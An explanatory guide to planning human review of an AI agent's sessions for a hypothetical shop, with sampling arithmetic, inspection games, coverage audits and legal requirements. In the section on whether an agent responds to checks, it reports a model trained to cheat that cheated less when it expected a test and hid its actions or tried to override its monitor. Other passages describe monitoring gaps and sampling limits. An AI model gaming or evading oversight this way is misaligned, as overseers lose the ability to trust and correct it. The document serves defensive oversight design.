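The best evidence on targeting comes from workplace inspections. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme that listed hazardous workplaces based on their high injury rates two years earlier. When a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software chose at random which workplaces to inspect, so the researchers could compare inspected workplaces with similar ones left out by chance.

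On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers then used statistical models to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by choosing workplaces differently while doing the same number of inspections.

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times as many |
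| Most injuries predicted by the model | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

The 9% estimate is less certain than it looks. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a smaller effect. An inspection reduced serious injuries by only 4%, or 0.8 injuries, during the inspection year and the following three. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a result this strong about 7% of the time. But OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the comparison workplaces too, so this analysis probably understates the effect. The gains from better targeting are also estimates of what would have happened, since OSHA didn't try the other rules.

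Most of the gain came from simply using more years of injury data. A workplace can have one terrible year by chance, and *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post about the study on the blog Conversable Economist, points out that four years of injuries are a better sign of a lasting hazard. The shop can likewise rank kinds of session on several months of findings instead of last week's, and may get most of the benefit without a complicated model.

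The rules in the last two rows of the table have different aims. One sends inspectors where the regulator expects the most harm, and the other sends them where it expects inspections to reduce harm the most. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) argues that a regulator should in theory prefer the second, because the most dangerous workplaces aren't always the ones that respond to an inspection. In practice the two rules did about equally well. One likely reason is that a 9% reduction prevents more injuries where there are more to begin with. Harm may also be easier to predict than the effect of an inspection. In an appendix, Johnson and colleagues built both rules from earlier data and applied them to later years. The rule based on predicted injuries did at least as well as the one based on predicted effects, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

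The two aims could lead the shop to review very different sessions. Suppose that in one kind of session, thieves use stolen customer accounts, and the goods have left the warehouse by the time anyone reads the record. In another kind, a badly written rule makes the agent issue gift cards for the wrong amount.

| Kind of session | Problem rate | Loss per problem | Expected loss per session | Loss averted if a reviewer notices a problem | Value of one review |
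|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | 5% | $300 | $15 | $10 | $0.25 |
| Wrong gift card | 1% | $100 | $1 | $2,000 | $10 |

The stolen accounts cause 15 times as much loss per session, but reading those records achieves very little because the shop already knows about the thefts. It would do better to ask for more proof of identity before the agent takes an order. By contrast, a reviewer who notices one wrong gift card can get the rule rewritten, which prevents another 20 errors.

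The shop can estimate the loss averted, L in the value-of-review formula, from its own findings. For each problem, someone should record how much money the shop recovered, whether the problem exposed a defect, and how many similar problems occurred in the weeks before and after the repair. Reviewers who find 20 problems a week would have about 250 records after three months, enough to calculate a rough average for each common kind of session, though the shop would still have to guess for rare kinds.

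Choosing sessions by risk can fail if success is measured poorly. Conversable Economist describes how the US tax authority favours audits where wrongdoing is easy to prove, and so audits many people on low incomes. If it audited ten people with incomes above $10 million, nine audits might find nothing while the tenth brought in $500,000. Similarly, if the shop judged its reviewers by how often they found a problem, they would learn to pick sessions with misapplied discounts. Correcting a $20 discount in each of ten sessions saves $200, while reading ten sessions and finding only one problem, a leaking customer list, could save thousands.

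## Keeping part of the review random

The shop's monitor flags about 140 sessions a week, and reviewers have time to read 60 more. If they draw these at random from the 9,860 unflagged sessions, they have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of noticing a problem in each one, so they will find one roughly every 33 weeks. This reading takes 12 hours a week and costs $600, so a manager who judges it by the number of problems found will see almost no return.

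The readings are still useful because they put an upper bound on how many problems the monitor could be missing, and they can reveal kinds of problem it wasn't set up to detect. They also supply data for correcting the shop's risk scores. If people might cheat, random selection stops them from working out which sessions won't be reviewed.

### Estimating what the monitor misses

Flagged sessions alone can't show how often the agent goes wrong, so someone has to read sessions that the monitor passed.

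At sixty sessions a week, reviewers read 600 in ten weeks. If they find no problems but would miss half of any present, the rule of three puts the problem rate among unflagged sessions below 3 ÷ (600 × 0.5), or 1%. That means at most about 99 problem sessions a week, although the true number in this example is 10.

| Time | Random readings | Upper limit on missed problems a week, if all readings are clean | Chance that all are clean if the monitor misses 10 a week |
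|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 60 | 986 | 97% |
| 10 weeks | 600 | 99 | 74% |
| 1 year | 3,120 | 19 | 21% |

Even if random review finds no problems for ten weeks, the shop can't say that its monitor catches most problems, because the monitor flags 40 a week and could be missing twice as many. If reviewers find one problem in the 600 readings, the best estimate is 33 missed problems a week, but anything from about 1 to 180 is plausible. The shop should report that range to its managers instead of the single estimate.

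### Problems the monitor was not built to see

A monitor checks for the kinds of harm its designers had in mind, which is probably why Anthropic's filters didn't pass the two mass deletions of computing jobs on to a human reviewer. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, the monitors check for deception, sabotage, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation, among other things. The commentary suggests adding a category for anything the monitor can't make sense of.

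The shop's reviewers can do the same with random sessions. They should check for known problems and also answer an open question, such as "Did the agent do anything you can't explain?" Reviewers who have only a list of known harms will tend to miss whatever the monitor missed.

Every kind of session should have some chance of selection. Anthropic leaves out steps in which the agent calls no tool, on the theory that they can't do damage, and thezvi objects to any such safe zone. At the shop, the agent could promise a refund the policy doesn't allow in a chat reply, without calling a tool, and the customer would expect the money.

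How soon random review finds an unflagged defect depends mostly on how common it is.

| Problem sessions the defect causes, none of them flagged | Average wait at 60 random readings a week |
|---|---|
| 200 a week | 1.6 weeks |
| 50 a week | 6.6 weeks |
| 10 a week | 33 weeks |
| 1 a week | 6 years |
| 1 a year | More than 300 years |

Random review therefore suits common defects. It will almost never find a rare disaster. Even if the shop tripled the readings, it would wait more than a century on average to find one, so it has to rely on limits and approvals instead.

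The same arithmetic applies to software that reviews only a sample. Where Anthropic's monitor examines 0.02% of internal traffic, a kind of misbehaviour would have to occur about 15,000 times for the monitor to have a 95% chance of examining at least one case.

### Risk scores that learn only from inspected sessions

Suppose the shop trains a risk score on its reviewers' findings. At first it rates refunds as risky, with problems in 2% of sessions, and address changes as fairly safe, at 0.5%. Reviewers who follow the score read only refunds. Then thieves learn to redirect parcels, and the true rate for address changes rises to 3%. The score doesn't change, because nobody reads those sessions and there are no new findings to update it. Each month, reviewers add more findings about refunds and, following the score, continue to read only refunds.

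Reading ten randomly chosen address changes a week would correct this. Over 20 weeks, reviewers would notice about three problems. If the old rate of 0.5% were still right, they would have about a 1.4% chance of noticing three or more.

Tax authorities have long faced this difficulty. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) aims most of its audits at returns that look likely to understate tax. Its National Research Program also picks about 15,000 returns a year by stratified random sampling and checks them almost line by line. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS uses these random audits to train a score that helps choose the targeted audits, and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid. One recent estimate put the gap at $441 billion. The IRS excludes the targeted audits' results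 from both the training and this part of the tax-gap estimate.

Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the program has shrunk in recent years. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure the gap. They treated the program's records from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and tested several methods of selecting 600 returns a year from them. Audit results became available after a one-year delay, as they usually do at the IRS.

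| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias in the estimate | Scatter in the estimate | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted understatement | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random, with better odds for risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
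| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bias is the error that remains after averaging many repetitions of the simulation, and scatter is how much the estimate varies from one repetition to the next. Choosing 10% at random cut the bias by a factor of more than 2.5. It also sacrificed little revenue, since the differences in tax recovered among the first three methods were within the margin of error.

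The third method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns for which a model makes similar predictions. It gives riskier groups a higher chance of selection, then draws at random within the chosen group. To estimate the total, it weights each result by the return's chance of selection, as the shop does when it samples its groups at different rates. This weighting removes the bias but increases the scatter. Giving every group a minimum chance of selection reduces that scatter.

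Henderson and colleagues prefer this method because the law and IRS policy call for unbiased estimates, but the shop has no such duty. Counting both bias and scatter, a single estimate from the third method would typically have been off by about 31%, compared with about 10% for the mixture with 10% random audits. The unbiased method's advantage appears when estimates are averaged over many years, because averaging reduces scatter but may not reduce bias.

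These results support random audits more strongly than the first row suggests. Every method began with two years of entirely random audits, so even the one that always picked the highest prediction had learned from a random sample. The study doesn't show what would happen to a score developed without such a sample.

The 10% figure doesn't suit the shop, though. Nearly half of the random tax audits found an understatement of at least $200, so 60 of them a year gave the model plenty to learn from. If the shop chose 10% of its 200 weekly readings at random, reviewers would notice a problem in an unflagged session about once in two years. The shop can still record each session's chance of selection, as the tax study did. It can also train its score on targeted and random findings together, which improved predictions in that study.

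### A small inspection game

Random selection is also useful when someone is trying to avoid inspection. Suppose 100 customers a week claim that a $200 parcel never arrived, and the agent refunds them. Reading a session costs $10 and, if the claim is false, has a 50% chance of exposing it in time to stop the refund. A customer the shop catches gets no refund and loses $800 through a closed account and a fraud report. Suppose also, pessimistically, that all these customers would cheat if it were profitable.

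| | Shop reads the session | Shop doesn't read it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer cheats | Customer −$300, shop −$110 | Customer +$200, shop −$200 |
| Customer is honest | Customer $0, shop −$10 | Customer $0, shop $0 |

The −$300 is the average of winning $200 and losing $800. The shop's −$110 is the cost of reading plus half of a $200 refund.

If the shop never reads these sessions, everyone cheats. If it reads them all, nobody cheats, and the shop is tempted to stop reading because it finds nothing. In the game's only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, both sides act at random. Let q be the share of claims the shop reads and c the share of customers who cheat:

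- Cheating breaks even when 200 × (1 − q) = 300 × q, so q = 40%.
- Reading breaks even when c × 0.5 × 200 = 10, so c = 10%.

At this point the shop loses an average of $20 a claim, or $2,000 a week. It can lose much less by announcing that it will read 41 of every 100 claims, chosen at random, and doing so. Cheating would then lose money on average, so a customer who believes the announcement has no reason to try it, and the shop pays only $410 a week for reading. But the readings will then find no fraud, and a manager may cancel them as useless. The shop should write down in advance that a lack of findings is no reason to stop.

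The selection must also be unpredictable. If reviewers read the first 41 claims each week, a cheat who works this out will wait until Friday and face no risk of review, even though the shop reads as many claims as it would under random selection.

Reviewers can read less if they are better at detecting false claims. If they caught 80% of them, reading 26 of the 100 would be enough. Real customers don't know these probabilities, so deterrence depends on what they believe about the shop's checks.

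The 60 general random readings deter almost nobody. Each unflagged session has a 0.6% chance of being selected, and a cheat has a 0.3% chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be about 330 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. To deter fraud, the shop has to concentrate its random checks on the few kinds of session where cheating is profitable.

### Whether an agent responds to checks

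The game applies to people around the agent, including customers and any contractor who might hide poor work on its set-up. It doesn't apply to a faulty refund tool, which sends money to the wrong account just as often whether the shop reviews 40% of refunds or none. The shop gains nothing by keeping its inspection plan secret from the tool, but random selection still helps to find and measure such faults.

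An agent could change its behavior if it can tell when checks are likely. In one experiment that thezvi describes, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by cheating. On impossible coding tasks, this model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating. Before that training, the same wording made no significant difference to how much the model cheated. When the trained model expected a check, it often tried to hide what it had done or override the monitor.

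This experiment shows that a model can respond to inspection, but not that inspection makes it safe. The researchers had trained the model to cheat, and it responded partly by concealment. The shop also has no equivalent of the $800 penalty for a language model, so it can't calculate how often it would have to check a model to deter it.

To make the checks hard to anticipate, software should choose the sessions after they end, using random numbers that the agent can neither read nor influence. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring leaves out some work in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could predict. Its models didn't name these gaps when it asked them to guess the monitoring's main weaknesses, which is mildly reassuring. Giving all work some chance of selection would remove such gaps.

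### Sessions missing from the list

A random sample covers only the list it is drawn from. If the shop samples only its website chats because it has forgotten that the agent also answers emails, reading more chats won't reveal a problem in the emails.

Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers, software that blocks help with biological weapons, did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Someone had applied a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. Reviewers therefore received nothing from these platforms, just as they would have if there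 had been nothing to report.

Anthropic then had a Claude model search every message the contractors had sent. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercise conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

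The reading only partly supports that conclusion. Even if the readers missed nothing in the thirty clean conversations, misuse could still occur in up to about 10% of the exercises. The Next Web also doesn't mention anyone reading a random sample of the conversations that the model had marked as harmless, so the conclusion depends heavily on the model's search.

The problem was that Anthropic's February risk report hadn't considered the contractor platforms at all, not that the sample was too small. If the platforms had been on a list from which Anthropic drew one exchange in 5,000, the sample would have included about 26,600 of their exchanges. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely.

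A second list proved incomplete that summer. After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of records. Staff noticed the missing set in August because they were assembling the records again for another purpose, to collect material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

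The shop should deliberately look for missing channels by comparing its list of channels with an inventory that doesn't depend on the session log. If one wrong setting can remove a channel from both lists, comparing them won't show that it's missing.

| Independent record | Gap it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The model supplier's bill | A channel or test site that nobody listed |
| The payment company's list of refunds | Refunds with no session record |
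| The email provider's log | Messages the agent sent outside the chat |
| The list of active access keys | Another department or company using the agent |

Suppose the payment company lists 1,500 refunds from the agent in a week, but the session records account for only 1,440. Reviewers should check the other 60 first, because neither the monitor nor the random draw could have selected them. An engineer can automate the comparison, so it takes reviewers' time only when the two totals differ.

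Once a month, the shop can also send a harmless test session through each known channel and confirm that it reaches both the monitor and the list for random selection. If reviewers draw a session and can't open its record, they should find out why, because replacing it with another session would hide the kind of gap they need to find.

### Setting the random share

The shop can set the number of random readings by deciding how large a hidden defect it will tolerate, and for how long. For a 95% chance of noticing the defect in time, it needs:

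**random readings a week = 3 ÷ (d × share of sessions spoiled × weeks allowed)**

Suppose the shop wants to notice, within ten weeks, a defect that spoils 1% of unflagged sessions, or about 100 a week. With a detection rate of 0.5, it needs 3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 × 10), or 60 readings a week. To notice the defect within four weeks, it would need 150 a week. To notice a defect that spoils only 0.1% of unflagged sessions within ten weeks, it would need 600 a week, three times the whole budget.

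At 140 flags a week, the random readings displace nothing, because reviewers already read every flagged session. If the monitor raised 540 flags a week, each random reading would replace a flagged one. With 60 random readings a week, the shop would then notice about 2.2 fewer problems a week, or 115 fewer a year.

That can still be worthwhile. If a hidden defect spoils 100 sessions a week and would otherwise last six months, random review finds it after 3.3 weeks on average and spares about 2,270 customers. Counting all problems equally, the random readings do more good than the flagged readings they replace if such a defect appears more than about once in 20 years. This comparison leaves out defects that the replaced readings would have exposed, but reviewers would probably find most of those defects anyway in the 140 flagged sessions they still read each week.

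A smaller random share makes sense when nearly all the possible harm lies in a few actions. Suppose a finance company's agent also handles 10,000 sessions a week, transferring more than $100,000 in each of 50 sessions and only looking up balances in the rest. A random sample of 60 sessions a week would include one of these transfers about once every three weeks. Reviewers could instead read all 50 transfer sessions in ten hours a week. The company should also require approval for any transfer it couldn't reverse.

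A defect that spoils 100 balance enquiries a week at $2 each does $200 of harm, while 60 random readings cost $600. Ten readings a week would be enough to keep testing the assumption that these sessions are harmless. The company should also keep them harmless by giving the agent no way to move money during an enquiry. If it later lets the agent change customers' bank details in the same sessions, it should return to at least 60 random readings until it knows how the agent uses this ability.

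## A year's review budget worked through

The shop's four reviewers can read 10,400 sessions a year. Reading 140 flagged and 60 random sessions every week would use all of that capacity and leave nothing for the launch, updates or incidents. The plan below covers the agent's first year, with a five-week launch and 47 weeks of routine operation.

| Use | Reviews | How the shop spends them | Problem sessions the next 100 would prevent or correct |
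|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2,600 | Rising from 200 to 800 a week | 9 |
| Updates | 2,060 | 300 for each of six large updates, about 37 for each of seven small ones | 10 |
| Incidents | 900 | A reserve for three serious incidents | 8 |
| Flagged sessions | 2,725 | 37 a week, with a second reading for 21 of them | 4 |
| Random sessions | 1,880 | 40 a week | 8 |
| Seeded cases | 235 | 5 a week | None directly |

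### What the next 100 reviews would add

Because the shop can no longer read all 140 flagged sessions, it adds the second filter, which passes on 37 a week, 32 of which contain a problem. The first reader notices 16 of the problems and passes the other 21 sessions as sound, though 16 of those also contain a problem. Even if a second reader catches only a quarter of the missed problems, 100 second readings would find 19, more than the next 100 readings would find in any row of the table. After two readings, most of what remains is probably harm that neither person can recognise. The shop could next read the 103 flagged sessions that the filter discards each week, but only eight of them contain a problem. Since 100 readings would find only about four problems, the shop leaves these sessions to the random draw.

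The other estimates are for a defect that spoils 0.1% of sessions, never triggers the monitor and draws no complaints. If reviewers read 40 random sessions a week, the defect spoils about 500 sessions before they notice it.

- **Launch:** After the 2,000 random readings in the launch plan, there is a 37% chance that the defect is still hidden. Another 100 readings would find it in about one in 20 of those cases, or 1.8% of the time, which spares an average of nine customers.
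- **Updates:** The 300 readings for a large update give reviewers time to compare 200 pairs and read 50 live sessions. The pairs come from about 3,300 rerun tasks and give an 81% chance of noticing the defect. Another 100 readings, spread over six updates, would raise this to 83%. If one of the six updates brings in such a defect, that spares about ten customers.
- **Incidents:** Suppose an incident leaves a 50% chance that a recent update introduced a more common defect, one that reviewers would notice in 1% of sessions. The first 100 readings spare about 160 customers on average, but the fourth 100 spare only eight, so the shop plans to stop at 300.
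- **Random sessions:** Another 100 readings a year add about two a week and spare 25 customers for each hidden defect. If one arrives unannounced every three years, that is about eight customers a year.

Because the shop now reads 40 random sessions a week instead of 60, it needs 15 weeks rather than ten to have a 95% chance of noticing a defect that spoils 1% of unflagged sessions.

These figures rest on guesses about how often defects arrive, and they count every problem session equally. The shop should replace the guesses with its own records and, where it can, weight each problem session by its cost in dollars. But launch, update, incident and random reviews have similar returns, so moving 100 reviews between them changes little. Leaving one out altogether is much worse. For example, without the update comparisons, a defect that arrived with an update would spoil about 400 more sessions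 on average.

If the incident reserve is still unspent in December, reviewers can use it on the agent's first Christmas returns.

### Even and concentrated reading

A simpler model isolates the effect of timing. Reviewers read only randomly chosen sessions, with a detection rate of 0.5. Each defect spoils 0.1% of sessions until a reviewer notices it, and the shop then repairs it immediately. The launch and four updates are spaced 10.4 weeks apart over the year, and later years continue the pattern. At 200 readings a week, a defect lasts ten weeks on average, as in the launch example, regardless of when it arrives.

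Suppose the shop instead reads 800 sessions a week for two weeks after each of these five events. That uses 8,000 readings and leaves 2,400 for the other 42 weeks, or 57 a week. One reading in 2,000 reveals the defect, so the expected number of sightings a week, h, is 0.4 during the heavy reading and 0.0286 afterwards. For a defect that is present at the start of a stretch of w weeks:

**chance it survives the stretch = e^(−h × w)**

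**average time it lasts within the stretch = (1 − e^(−h × w)) ÷ h**

| Stretch | Readings | Average time the defect lasts within it | Chance it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after an event | 1,600 | 1.38 weeks | 45% |
| The next 8.4 weeks | 480 | 7.47 weeks | 79% |

A defect that enters with an event has a 45% chance of reaching the quiet stretch, so it lasts an average of 1.38 + 0.45 × 7.47, or about 4.73 weeks, before the next event. It has a 35.3% chance of surviving until then, when the same calculation applies again, so its average total lifetime is 4.73 ÷ (1 − 0.353), or 7.3 weeks.

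A defect can also enter at an unknown time, for example when a supplier changes the model without notice. If it enters just as the heavy reading stops, it lasts 7.47 + 0.79 × 7.3, or about 13.2 weeks. If it enters just before the next event, it lasts 7.3 weeks. The average over all starting times is 10.3 weeks.

This defect spoils ten sessions a week. With concentrated reading, it therefore harms 27 fewer customers if it enters with an event and three more if it doesn't. Concentrated reading is the better schedule if more than about one defect in ten enters with a known event.

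Under even reading, a common defect that spoils 1% of sessions lasts one week. Concentrated reading cuts this to a quarter of a week if the defect enters with an event, but raises it to almost two weeks if it enters at an unknown time. The shop therefore benefits from concentrating its reading only if more than 56% of such defects arrive with events, a much higher share than rarer defects require. Complaints often reveal visible defects of this kind quickly, so the quiet weeks are less risky than calculated here.

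### When a different plan is better

The shop's flagged sessions are worth reading because most of them contain a problem. Suppose instead that the monitor caught only 5% of problem sessions and still raised 100 false alarms a week. Reading 100 of its flagged sessions would then reveal about one problem. If fewer than one in six flags point to a real problem, the shop would do better to review random sessions and updates instead while it improves the monitor.

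If the shop let its agent pay suppliers, one wrong payment could cost more than a year of wrong refunds. Suppose the agent made 50 payments a week of $30,000 each, one in 500 was wrong, and the shop could never recover the money. An approver who caught 80% of the errors would save an average of $48 per payment, and the half hour spent checking each one would cost $25. These approvals would take 25 of the 40 review hours each week, leaving time for only 75 readings.

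If a team changes its agent every week, it has no quiet weeks from which to move reviews to the busy ones. Each burst of heavy reading uses 1,600 reviews, so the whole budget covers six and a half bursts a year. The team should group its changes and read at an even rate.

If only the usual four reviewers did the heavy reading, each would spend a full working week on it. If fatigue lowered their detection rate from 50% to about 37% during the heavy weeks, defects that entered with an event would again last ten weeks, and concentrating the reading would gain nothing. The shop can avoid this by bringing in extra readers, as it does for the full launch.

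If the agent runs so few sessions that reviewers can read them all, the company only has to decide how carefully to read them and whether to do so before or after the agent acts.

### A payments agent with 300 sessions a week

A building firm uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent handles 300 sessions a week and makes one payment in each, for an average of $20,000. The firm also has 40 reviewer-hours. Suppliers allow a month for payment, so the firm can hold every payment until the next day and review it before the money leaves, which the shop can't do with its customer chats.

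About 30 payments a week go to a new or changed bank account. For each, an employee phones the supplier on a number the firm already had and does the other checks, which takes 20 minutes in total. That uses ten hours, and the other 30 hours are enough to read 150 of the remaining 270 sessions.

Suppose one in 500 of these payments is wrong and the firm would never get the money back. Reading a session costs $10 and has a 50% chance of catching an error if there is one, which saves $20 on average. Reading the other 120 sessions would cost $1,200 a week and save an average of $2,400, so the firm should raise its review budget to 64 hours. The shop can't justify a similar increase for its routine refunds.

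Once the firm reads everything, it doesn't need risk scores or random sampling, but it depends heavily on its reviewers' attention. Because only one payment in 500 is wrong, they will probably catch fewer than half of the errors. If they catch only a quarter, reading everything just breaks even. Planting five test errors a week would raise the share of sessions with a problem from 0.2% to 2% and let the firm check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

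The launch and updates also need less extra reading. The firm can begin with 150 payments a week, which the existing reviewers can read in full. For an update, it can rerun a month's work, about 1,300 sessions. If 6% turn out differently, reviewers need about 20 hours to compare the old and new results.

### Sharing reviewers between agents

In a quiet week, the shop's plan needs only 103 readings, or about 21 hours. A large update raises this to 403, and each of the last two weeks of the launch needs 800. A company with one agent must therefore pay for reviewers who are idle in quiet weeks, borrow people from other work or overload its usual four reviewers.

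A company with five such agents can share its reviewers. Between them, they can read 1,000 sessions a week.

| Week | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 515 |
| One agent has a large update | 815 |
| Two agents have large updates | 1,115 |
| All five have large updates | 2,015 |
| One agent is in the last weeks of its launch | 1,212 |

If each agent has six large updates a year, the company can schedule all 30 at one a week. When an incident needs 300 readings, the company can postpone that week's update. Launches still need help from outside the group. Reviewers should also spend some time on every agent in quiet weeks, because someone who has never seen a normal refund session can't help much when the refund agent needs extra readers.

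Sharing works less well when the same event affects every agent. If a supplier withdraws the model behind all five agents, the company needs both versions to be available for at least five weeks so that it can move one agent at a time. A flaw in the model could also cause incidents in several agents at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when demand exceeds it, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding people. The company should decide in advance which agents to pause.

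### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The areas covered include employment, education, critical infrastructure, access to essential services and law enforcement, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An agent that handles the shop's shoe refunds is probably not high-risk, but one that screens its job applicants could be.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the main duties for these areas from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties start on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws. A system in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Whether the Act covers the shop's recruitment agent could therefore depend on the shop's record of updates.

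Four articles of the Act deal directly with review. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers (roughly, the companies that develop AI systems) to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively, override its output and stop it safely. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article requires a specific number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

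*Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. Six months is too short for the shop. If it reads 40 random sessions a week, it takes almost a year to find a defect that spoils ten sessions a week, and by then the logs of the first spoiled sessions could be gone.

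Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish a template for the plan. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Recital 128 gives a change of software architecture as an example and also counts a change in intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count. The July amendment doesn't postpone these two articles by name, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems start on the later dates.

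Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. In the May 2026 version, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, gradual rollouts, continued monitoring after release and regular audits of whether human oversight still works. It also suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, and managing changes so that a small one doesn't have an outsized effect.

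Canada's federal government sets graded requirements for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The table shows part of the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Impact level | Typical effects | Expert review before launch | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | The system may decide | None |
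| II | Probably reversible, short-term | At least one expert | The system may decide | None |
| III | Hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert | A person decides | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Irreversible, perpetual | At least two experts | A person decides | Treasury Board |

Departments can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. They must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, putting the required safeguards in place doesn't lower a project's level, so a department can't move it from level III to level II just by adding a reviewer.

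These EU articles and Canadian grades don't set a minimum detection rate. A person could make every final decision in a department and still miss most errors, as Anthropic's paid testers did when they approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The shop should treat the legal duties as a minimum and also measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Records that an outsider can check

An auditor, regulator or new manager may want to know whether the shop used its 10,400 reviews well. The number of problems found is a poor measure, because it falls both when the agent improves and when reviewers stop paying attention. The shop should keep records that distinguish these two cases.

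| Record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The year's plan and every dated change to it | Whether the shop moved reviews for a stated reason |
| The full list behind each random draw, and the random numbers used | Whether repeating the draw selects the same sessions |
| For each reading: reason for selection, chance of selection, reviewer, time taken and verdict | Whether the estimates use the right weights and reviewers had enough time |
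| Seeded cases planted and caught | The detection rate, and whether it falls in busy weeks |
| For each defect: dates it entered, came to light and ended | Whether the delay lay in detection or repair |
| Flags and requests still waiting, with their age | Whether the shop had more work than its reviewers could do |

The outsider should also test the reviewers' judgment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests giving reviewers past cases at their normal working pace and comparing their verdicts with verdicts reached without time pressure. It also suggests having reviewers reconstruct what happened in a completed piece of work and identify where someone could have intervened. The outsider can then score their accuracy and check whether confident reviewers were right.

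Rereading old sessions is useful if the outsider picks the right ones. Thirty random sessions that reviewers passed will almost certainly contain no problems. In thirty flagged sessions that two readers passed, the outsider should find about nine more problems, if everyone's detection rate is 0.5 and they miss problems independently. Finding only one or two could mean that the shop's reviewers are better than it assumed, or that the outsider misses the same problems they do. Seeded cases can help show which explanation is right.

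A single slow discovery is weak evidence of bad planning, since by chance alone one defect in 20 lasts more than three times as long as the average. The outsider can learn more by repeating the next-100 calculation with the year's actual results. If second readings of flagged sessions found only two problems per 100, while comparisons after updates found three defects, the shop should move reviews from second readings to update comparisons next year.
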